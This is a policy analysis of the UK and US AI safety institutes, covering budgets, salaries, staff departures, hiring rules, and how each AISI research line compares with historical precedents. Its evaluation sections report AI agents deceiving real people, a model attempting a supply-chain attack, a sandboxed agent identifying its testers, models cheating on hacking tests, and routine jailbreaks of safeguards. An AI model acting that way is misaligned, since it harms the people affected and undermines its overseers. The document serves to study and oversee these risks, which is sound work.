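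The National Academies assessed NIST's buildings in the same year and found that more than 60% fell short of the Commerce Department's standard for acceptable condition, and that overdue maintenance came to more than $800 million. The report estimated that the state of the buildings reduced researchers' productivity by 10% to 40%, a range so wide that it can only be rough. It recommended spending $420 million to $550 million a year on the buildings for at least 12 years.

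Unlike metrologists, AI testers don't need rooms with a perfectly steady temperature. The buildings matter to them mainly because CAISSI competes for money inside an organisation that must pay for such large repairs. Even the lower of the two annual sums is 42 times CAISSI's budget.

### AISI's people and money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had more than 100 technical staff by July 2026, according to DSIT (2026). Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year.

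AISI's technical salaries are outside the normal civil service pay framework for digital jobs. Each consists of an ordinary base salary and a "technical allowance", which grows with seniority until it makes up nearly half of the total. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert from August 2026, lists five levels, including these:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
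|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. Its *Director AISI* advertised the director's job in June at up to £162,500. The other salary ceiling is lower because it applies only to technical posts.

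At the autumn exchange rate, £145,000 is about $195,000. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research jobs in San Francisco at salaries starting around $300,000, plus shares. San Francisco is an expensive place to hire, so this comparison overstates the gap for someone who wants to live in London, but the gap is probably widening. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised jobs at levels 5 and 6 for £105,000 to £135,000. The range was the same two years later, and inflation had reduced its value.

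AISI has lost several leaders. Its former director, Ollie Ilott, moved to a more senior post in the ministry, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. An interim director from GCHQ followed, and by November 2026 AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. AISI's *Careers* now lists Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung left her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September to join AISI's board leadership as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

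The public explanations for these departures do not mention pay, though people who leave for money do not usually say so. Irving gave family reasons and is starting a nonprofit in California, and the government cited Leung's personal circumstances. Matt Clifford, who built the taskforce that became AISI, did go to a developer, Anthropic. He has since given up the chair of the research agency ARIA over that job, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, which found no evidence that he had behaved improperly.

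A few famous departures are weak evidence of how many other researchers leave each year. AISI's careers page listed no technical vacancies in November, possibly because its teams were full or because the move to the Cabinet Office had delayed hiring.

AISI also has priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. This figure is easy to misread as a budget, but it is the value of machines that AISI shares with other researchers. One of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole machine would need

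10²⁶ / (5,448 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.6 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about a year and a half, to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would begin to apply. AISI therefore has enough computing power to test models and to train small ones, but not to train its own frontier model.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million in October for testing, research and technical standards. This would nearly triple AISI's annual funding if spent in one year, or raise it to about £106 million if spread over three.

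### CAISSI's people and money

CAISSI receives $10 million a year. ABC News called this about one-eighth of the British budget, but it is closer to one-ninth of AISI's £66 million at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave the extra £120 million as $161 million. The small difference may be only rounding. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year including benefits and overheads, CAISSI's budget would pay for 40 researchers and leave nothing for computing.

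The American institute's staff have also had little job security. In February 2025 NIST's probationary employees, those in their first years in the job, were expecting to be dismissed at any moment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A new institute has an unusually large share of such employees. Fortune (2025) repeated reports that NIST might dismiss as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff.

The eventual losses were larger. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that NIST had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump's return to office. That figure includes people who resigned or accepted offers to leave, while the earlier one covered only planned dismissals. NIST's information technology laboratory, which does related work on testing and standards, lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left, a drop of almost a quarter if it replaced none of them.

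Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Chris Fall, the second director appointed in April 2026, resigned in July after three months. A developer considering sharing an unreleased model with CAISI now cannot be sure who will be in charge when the tests finish. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to give the institute more money and support.

### What has helped governments hire

British law normally requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition. AI companies often have new employees start work only a week after they apply. AISI took this problem to the Civil Service Commission in 2024, and together they tried "class approvals". These let AISI hire a small number of people for certain kinds of job without an open competition, provided that it gave them technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly on its use of the exemption.

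The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) judges the trial a success. The Commission has since let AISI's ministry make more of these appointments and extended the method to other organisations. The article does not compare the new recruits with those AISI would have found otherwise. But the Commission's job is to protect open competition, so it had little reason to loosen the rules if AISI had been abusing them.

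Without a competition, ministers or managers may hire their friends. The Civil Service Commission (2024) wrote to departments in August 2024 about appointments by exception, after several had attracted attention, and stressed the importance of public trust in them. Its published lists can make hiring without a competition look more common than it is, because they count every secondment as an exception even if the person won a competition. The Civil Service Commission (2025) lists a 24-month temporary appointment for AISI's head of testing, approved in April 2025.

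Short terms attract people who would not join the civil service for life, and DARPA has relied on them for decades. But if researchers stay for two years on average, an institute with 100 researchers has to replace 50 of them every year. If each newcomer takes six months to become useful, a quarter of the researchers' time goes on learning the job. An average stay of four years would halve both figures.

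Security vetting makes short terms harder still. AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. AISI's 2024 advert offered terms of 12 to 24 months, so a researcher who moved from California for one of these jobs might not qualify for clearance until the job ended. AISI has plenty of work that needs no clearance, but the tests that only a government can run often require it.

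Secondments let an institute borrow experts without matching their pay, because their employers can keep paying them. DSIT also had an exchange programme and a new team for finding AI specialists. There is little public evidence of how well AI secondments work, and an expert who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to embarrass it.

A contractor-run laboratory can avoid civil service pay scales. Los Alamos and Livermore have kept weapons designers for decades this way, which is encouraging, though there were hardly any private employers those designers could have worked for instead.

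A sense of mission may matter most. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than companies. Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved because coordination was important and short of resources. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave, he called the job his favourite so far. He also thought bureaucratic friction had eased because good results had earned the institute more freedom.

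Irving chose this kind of work, so we cannot learn much from his satisfaction about the people who turned AISI down. Researchers who want to reduce the risks of AI can now also do so outside government, at a well-funded nonprofit such as METR.

### When AI does more of the research

Some people expect the hiring problem to shrink as AI systems take over more of the research. On this view, a government should worry less about how many researchers it has and more about their access to models and computing power.

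Suppose that AI agents can do 80% of the work in an evaluation, ten times as fast as people, and that people still have to do the rest. A job that used to take 100 days now takes

20 + 80/10 = 28 days.

The team works about 3.6 times as fast, so 30 people with agents can do slightly more than 100 could without them. But people's work now takes 20 of the 28 days, so the total could not fall below 20 however fast the agents became. People spend those days on the hardest decisions, such as what to test and whether a strange result comes from the model or from a fault in the test. An institute would therefore need fewer researchers, but their ability would matter more, and the best researchers are the ones developers most want to hire.

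Developers have the same tools, so an institute's workload will grow too. In The Star, Leung said she lost sleep over "the relative speed of the technology" compared with governments. If developers produce new models three times as often, an institute that works 3.6 times as fast gains very little. Some studies, such as those that measure how much a model helps human volunteers, will hardly speed up.

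The case for access is stronger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, failed. One failure is weak evidence, but it fits the argument that a larger staff can't easily make up for poor access.

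Irving joined AISI thinking that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside a developer, but he now considers that view "a bad take". Full-scale reinforcement learning and access to the complete internals of the newest models are still easier to get in a company. But he thinks company researchers, partly through groupthink, wrongly treat work that needs these resources as the most important and leave other approaches to outsiders. An institute with limited access could therefore do valuable alignment research, even if it could not examine a new model thoroughly.

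Relying on AI agents would also make an institute depend on developers for both the models it tests and the agents that test them. When the White House asked companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI, AISI could still use models already on sale. It could also fall back on open-weight models, though these lag behind the best closed ones. But agents built on one company's model may share the weaknesses of that company's next model and so fail to notice them. People skilled enough to recognise mistakes would have to repeat some of the agents' work by hand.

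### Renewals and hidden faults

AISI will soon have better evidence on whether it can keep its staff, because its 24-month appointments from the spring of 2025 end in the spring of 2027. If it published how many people it wanted to keep, how many stayed and where the others went, outsiders could see whether people were leaving over pay. If most of those who left went to nonprofits that do similar work, the public would lose less than if they went to developers. It would be just as useful to know how many candidates declined an offer, and why.

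An experiment could test whether staff numbers still matter. Developers could hide a known fault in each of ten models and ask eight teams to look for them. The teams would be large or small, with or without AI agents, and with or without the models' weights, with one team for each combination. Each comparison, such as large teams against small ones, would have 40 attempts on each side. If one side found 30 faults and the other 20, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 45. The true interval would be wider, because a good team would tend to find many of the faults. But the experiment could detect a large effect, and it would cost far less than finding out by hiring another hundred researchers.

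## The UK institute's research, line by line, against the historical record

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025 and still on its website in late 2026, explains how the institute chooses what to research. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make much worse, and solutions that a state body is best placed to deliver.

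The last of these criteria resembles the four questions in the opening section: whether a line of research needs access or knowledge that only the state has, whether anyone else would do it, whether it benefits from independence from developers, and whether it can be sustained under public-sector pay, budgets and politics. The answers are very different for each of AISI's main lines of research.

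### What has changed since 2024

In November 2024 the institute mostly tested models. According to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, it had evaluated 16 models, looking at hacking, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and effects on society. The 2025 agenda kept all of these and added crime and the spread of AI through businesses and public services. It also gave much more space to solutions, including alignment and "control", which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

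AISI has since built several things it planned in 2025, including simulated computer networks for hacking tests and a software library for experiments on overseeing AI agents. Its posts from 2026 also cover work the agenda hardly mentioned, such as tests of specialised AI tools for biology. AISI staff now test the systems developers use to monitor models inside their own companies. AISI also had to make its testing environment more secure after an accident during one of its tests.

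### Tests of dangerous capability

A cyber range is a simulated network where an AI agent can attempt a whole attack instead of a single puzzle. Early in 2026 AISI tested seven models on two ranges it had built. By early May it had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, the second model to do so. AISI also had more than 80 shorter automated tests by May 2025, and its experts question models by hand to learn how much human help an agent needs.

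Hacking tests do not depend much on the state. METR, the developers and private security firms all run them, and AISI did some of its work with one such firm, Irregular. The government mainly contributes knowledge of which attacks matter most, through the National Cyber Security Centre. Independence helps when the result affects competition between companies. In July AISI and the American institute jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. That finding would have been less credible from an American developer, although the American government is hardly neutral either.

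The case for the state doing this work is stronger in chemistry and biology, but outsiders can see less of it. AISI left the details out of its agenda because they are sensitive. Ilott and Leung mention uplift trials with volunteers such as novices and computer science students, but add that AISI cannot publish all its results.

The nuclear weapons laboratories are the older bodies most like this part of AISI. Only one precedent supports extending their example to biology, the government's tests of Anthropic's models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. For hacking, the closest precedent is NIST's long and uneasy work with the NSA on encryption, which provides several cases and mixed evidence on the value of secrecy.

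Dangerous tests can also cause harm. During AISI's own hacking tests, agents deceived real people, a failure of containment similar to the CDC's contaminated COVID-19 test kits. AISI later investigated why one of the models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. By the end of September, AISI had built a simulation of this behaviour and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI learned from its accident quickly, but a government tester has to be at least as careful as the companies it tests.

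### Tests of developers' safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add other systems to catch what the models miss. AISI checks whether these safeguards would stop someone determined to get past them. One of its public contributions is AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents. When AISI tested leading models on these tasks, they complied surprisingly often.

"Every time we did safeguard testing, we jailbroke the model," Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026, meaning that the testers had got past the safeguards. Three months earlier, Computer Weekly had reported AISI's view that safeguards appeared to be improving. Both statements can be true if safeguards now take longer to defeat. A minister cannot use a test that every model fails to judge which model is safer, so the time and skill the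 testers needed are more informative than the failure itself.

Developers employ people to attack their safeguards and pay outsiders who find faults. An independent tester is still useful because developers have an interest in finding that their safeguards work. According to the UK government, AISI passes its findings to developers so they can fix the faults.

Fewer people have a commercial reason to test protections for open-weight models, which developers cannot repair once others have copied them. In October 2026 AISI assessed one such protection, removing dangerous material from the training data of AI models of proteins. It worked without doing much other damage, but the protection might not last if someone trained the model further.

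This work most resembles the product tests of the old National Bureau of Standards. The dispute over the battery additive AD-X2 shows how a company can turn politicians against a tester, and the Grenfell inquiry shows what can happen when manufacturers pay the tester. AISI depends on developers for access but not for fees, so it has avoided the second problem.

### Methods of evaluation

In April 2026 AISI put an open-source AI agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Although AISI had taken some precautions to hide where the agent was, it identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A test of one agent in one environment does not show how often this happens, but it is a warning against assuming that a model cannot tell who is testing it.

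AISI has since found other faults in its methods. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. It also found that giving agents more computing power changed how capable they seemed and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. A developer might have noticed the same problems, but would have had less reason to publish results that cast doubt on its own test scores.

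Some of the work is about saving money. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, testers need about 96 runs to estimate its success rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, but only about 18 if it succeeds 95% of the time. AISI has released a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough. Like Inspect, AISI's main testing program, the tool is free to use.

None of this requires state secrets, and NIST, METR and university researchers also work on methods. They may still produce too little of this research, because anyone can copy a better method without paying its inventor. The most similar older institutions are the measurement institutes, which have a long and good record.

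Research on methods is also the politically safest of AISI's lines of work, which makes it tempting to do only that. AISI could follow the Bureau of Standards after AD-X2 and develop excellent methods but issue no verdicts on particular models.

### Effects on people

AISI's largest published experiment tested how well AI models can change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 76,977 adults in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The team came from AISI, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and *Science* published the results in December 2025.

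Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 and then discussed it with one of 19 models. The researchers had told the model to persuade the person of a particular position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts. After an average of nine minutes, participants rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation. It averaged 9.4 points across all conditions.

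The researchers also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message written by it | 2.9 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Open models that picked the most persuasive of several draft replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
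| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the training that turns a raw model into a finished product. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much to gain 3.5 points from size alone. A model small enough to run on a laptop, when given help choosing its replies, was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Governments that watch only for very large models could therefore miss a small one that is highly persuasive.

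Information about the person made the AI only slightly more persuasive, although many people had feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments. The 95% interval for the effect was 0.2 to 0.6 points. With a study a hundredth of the size, the interval would have been about ten times as wide, too wide to distinguish a small effect from none.

Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive, but often less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. They compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Models in these settings made 22 claims per conversation, of which between six and seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared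 with about one inaccurate claim in the average conversation.

The false claims probably did not make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for ever more facts may run out of reliable ones.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. But the participants were paid volunteers, and the authors acknowledge that few people may choose to have long, fact-filled political arguments with a chatbot in ordinary life.

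The study could have been done outside government, since it used no secrets and most of the models were on sale or free to download. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland that appeared in *Nature* the same week and shared some of the same authors. Independence from the companies mattered more, because OpenAI had little reason to publicise that the newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but that its claims were accurate about 13 percentage points less often.

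Many people would also be uneasy about a government learning how best to change its citizens' political opinions. AISI and its partners dealt with this sensibly by registering their plans in advance, publishing their code and getting approval from ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and from AISI's own review board. The results are also public, so ministers have no private advantage from them.

In this line of work, AISI most resembles a public health agency. The nearest precedent is the COVID-19 Infection Survey, which also combined a state body, a university and a very large number of volunteers. But the survey sampled households at random and returned to them repeatedly, so it could track the epidemic. The persuasion study shows how AI can change volunteers' opinions, but it doesn't measure how much AI is changing opinion in Britain.

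AISI has begun work closer to surveillance, such as an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use. A university would struggle to continue such work for decades. However, the case for the state doing it rests mainly on the infection survey. Tracking lost jobs or misled voters could also embarrass ministers far more than an experiment does.

### Structured arguments that a system is safe

AISI has written several outlines and templates to show developers what a safety case, as such an argument is called, should contain. In one, AISI imagined an AI agent working inside a developer and asked how the company could show that the agent would not leak sensitive information. The argument depends on three claims:

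- the testers have drawn out the agent's full ability to steal data;
- the protections work at least as well in real use as they did in the tests;
- the developer estimates the chance of a leak cautiously.

The exercise showed how much a developer would have to establish. Someone who is 95% sure of each of the three claims may be only 85% sure that all of them are true. The agent was hypothetical, so the exercise did not show that any real system was safe.

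Adding more protections helps less if they share a weakness. Three protections that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but still one in ten if the same actions get past all of them. Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that current safety methods could all fail for the same reason, and that they would not provide "a lot of nines", the engineer's term for reliability such as 99.999%.

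Irving started AISI's safety case team soon after he arrived in 2024, and the institute later split it into several teams because, according to *Reflections on AISI*, different risks needed different work. When AISI began studying control, no developer had protections in place against a model that worked against its own company, so researchers had to invent protections to test. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring systems for this purpose, which AISI can now test instead.

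Developers know most about their own systems and should usually write the safety cases. Independent reviewers are harder to find, although METR has reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. AISI can do this work with a few good people, so public-sector pay is less of an obstacle. But it has no power to accept or reject a safety case, and a company can ignore its criticism.

The closest precedent for reading safety cases is the weapons laboratories' yearly letters to the President, but those letters concern devices the laboratories designed themselves. The most direct warning is the Nimrod disaster, in which everyone involved relied on a safety case that nobody had properly checked. The judgment that AISI should concentrate on reading safety cases therefore rests largely on that one disaster.

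### Alignment research

Alignment is the hardest line of research to judge, because it could be the most important but seems the least suited to a government. AISI's in-house alignment work has focused on honesty. If people could be sure an AI system was honest, they could ask it about other dangers and use it to help with further safety research.

Researchers following the AISI agenda seek "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system trained to convergence will have some property, such as answering honestly. They then need evidence that real training comes close enough to this ideal. It may fall short if, for example, the model never tries some kinds of behaviour.

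One method they study is debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope the honest debater will win, because it can point out the flaw in a lie. Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters and physics problems, and found that a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it.

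Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check ten. If the honest debater does not know which step is false and picks ten at random, the liar goes undetected 95% of the time. In more elaborate versions, each step can hide a long argument of its own.

AISI said in 2025 that it was optimistic about solving this problem. That June, Irving and two co-authors published a version of debate meant to avoid it, with a proof that depends on a restrictive assumption. But in August 2026 Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the field still had no good solution.

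#### Irving's reasons

Irving joined the institute from Google DeepMind mainly to advise on policy. He wrote in 2024 that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks well enough to help companies act more cautiously. He thought senior technical people were even scarcer in policy than in safety research. All but one of the people he consulted thought AISI was the better choice. He also said that safety work inside a developer tends to speed up AI as well, which he had found uncomfortable. He told TIME that commercial pressure was part of the problem, because developers could not easily put safety first even if they wanted to.

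These are good reasons for a government to employ someone like Irving, but most are not reasons for it to do alignment research. As he prepared to leave AISI, he wrote that its work is sometimes good because it belongs to the government, and sometimes because it is an independent organisation full of talented people. A nonprofit can have the second advantage too, and he has since co-founded one, Resolution, to work on aligning AI far more capable than people.

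#### Would developers do it better?

Developers can try an alignment method on their newest models, see what goes wrong and try again. This has worked well for most of machine learning. According to Irving, his disagreement with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, goes back to about 2018, when both were at OpenAI. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as developers made it more capable, while Irving expected something to change once models became more capable than the people supervising them.

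Irving gave an example from DeepMind, where he worked on a chatbot called Sparrow. It had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after the team trained it on poetry, it would write viciously racist poems. The interviewer objected that Sparrow was a much weaker model and that better ones might apply what they had learned more sensibly. Irving agreed that they might, but thought developers were relying on that too much.

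Irving's stronger argument is that developers soon notice and fix a new training method that makes a model less capable, but if the method makes a very capable model less trustworthy, they may notice only when it is too late to correct the problem. Trial and error may therefore improve abilities more reliably than alignment. He wants mathematicians to look in advance for the point where current methods would fail, and says that developers have begun to express interest in such theory but still do little of it.

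This supports doing alignment research outside the developers, but it doesn't show that the researchers should be civil servants. Theorists at universities need little secret information, and an academic can work on one problem for decades. Resolution can also pay mathematicians well. Researchers outside the companies will find it hard to check a theory against the largest training runs, whoever employs them.

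#### What AISI has produced

AISI's own alignment research has produced some useful results, including two from studies that did not need a government's special access. Irving described work by David Africa showing that training a model to be more consistent can accidentally make its written reasoning harder for people to follow. This matters because developers rely on that reasoning to oversee their models. The other study used open-weight models to confirm that training in which a model can cheat to get a reward may make it behave badly elsewhere.

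Up to late October 2026, AISI had posted far more about testing models, including for signs of misalignment, than about new ways of aligning them. Posts are an imperfect measure because theorists mostly publish papers. Still, the institute's biggest contribution to alignment may be the work of the 60 outside teams it funds through the Alignment Project.

Of the older bodies, AISI's alignment team most resembles the National Physical Laboratory, where Donald Davies's small group had the idea of sending data in packets but could not build a national network itself. AISI's theorists would likewise depend on developers to use anything they discovered. The comparison is limited because it draws on one laboratory's experience with a problem that proved solvable within a few years.

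The best argument for keeping some alignment researchers in AISI is that a developer has little reason to publicise a proof that its main safety method cannot work, and a minister may need someone on the staff who can understand such a proof. AISI's directors could hardly have judged the limits of current techniques in their November letter without people who worked on the problem. A small team may be enough for this, but it would have to be good enough to recruit from the same pool as Anthropic and Resolution.

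### How well each line fits

The table separates hacking from chemistry and biology because the case for state involvement is so different for each. "Strong" evidence means that several older bodies did similar work over a long period with similar results. A second precedent could easily overturn a judgment based on only one.

| Research line | Needs state access or knowledge? | Would others leave a gap? | Gains from independence? | Can it survive pay, budgets and politics? | Nearest precedent | Strength of evidence |
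|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological tests | Yes, for the most sensitive | Large | High | Probably, if vetted experts stay | Weapons specialists' tests of Anthropic's models | Moderate, **single precedent** |
| Hacking tests | Partly | Small | Moderate | Uncertain, because companies pay far more | NIST and the NSA on encryption | Moderate, several cases |
| Tests of safeguards | Partly | Moderate, larger for open-weight models | High | Probably, though failures may anger companies | Bureau of Standards product tests | Moderate, several cases |
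| Methods of evaluation | No | Moderate | Moderate | Yes | Measurement institutes | Strong, several cases |
| Effects on people and society | Rarely | Small for experiments, large for long-term tracking | High | Uncertain, because results may embarrass ministers | COVID-19 Infection Survey | Weak, **single precedent** |
| Safety cases | Partly | Small for writing them, large for checking them | High for checking | Yes, because it takes few people | Nimrod safety case | Weak, **single precedent** |
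| Alignment research | Rarely | Moderate, mainly in theory | Low for proofs, high for judging developers' methods | Doubtful beyond a small team | Packet switching at the National Physical Laboratory | Weak, **single precedent** |
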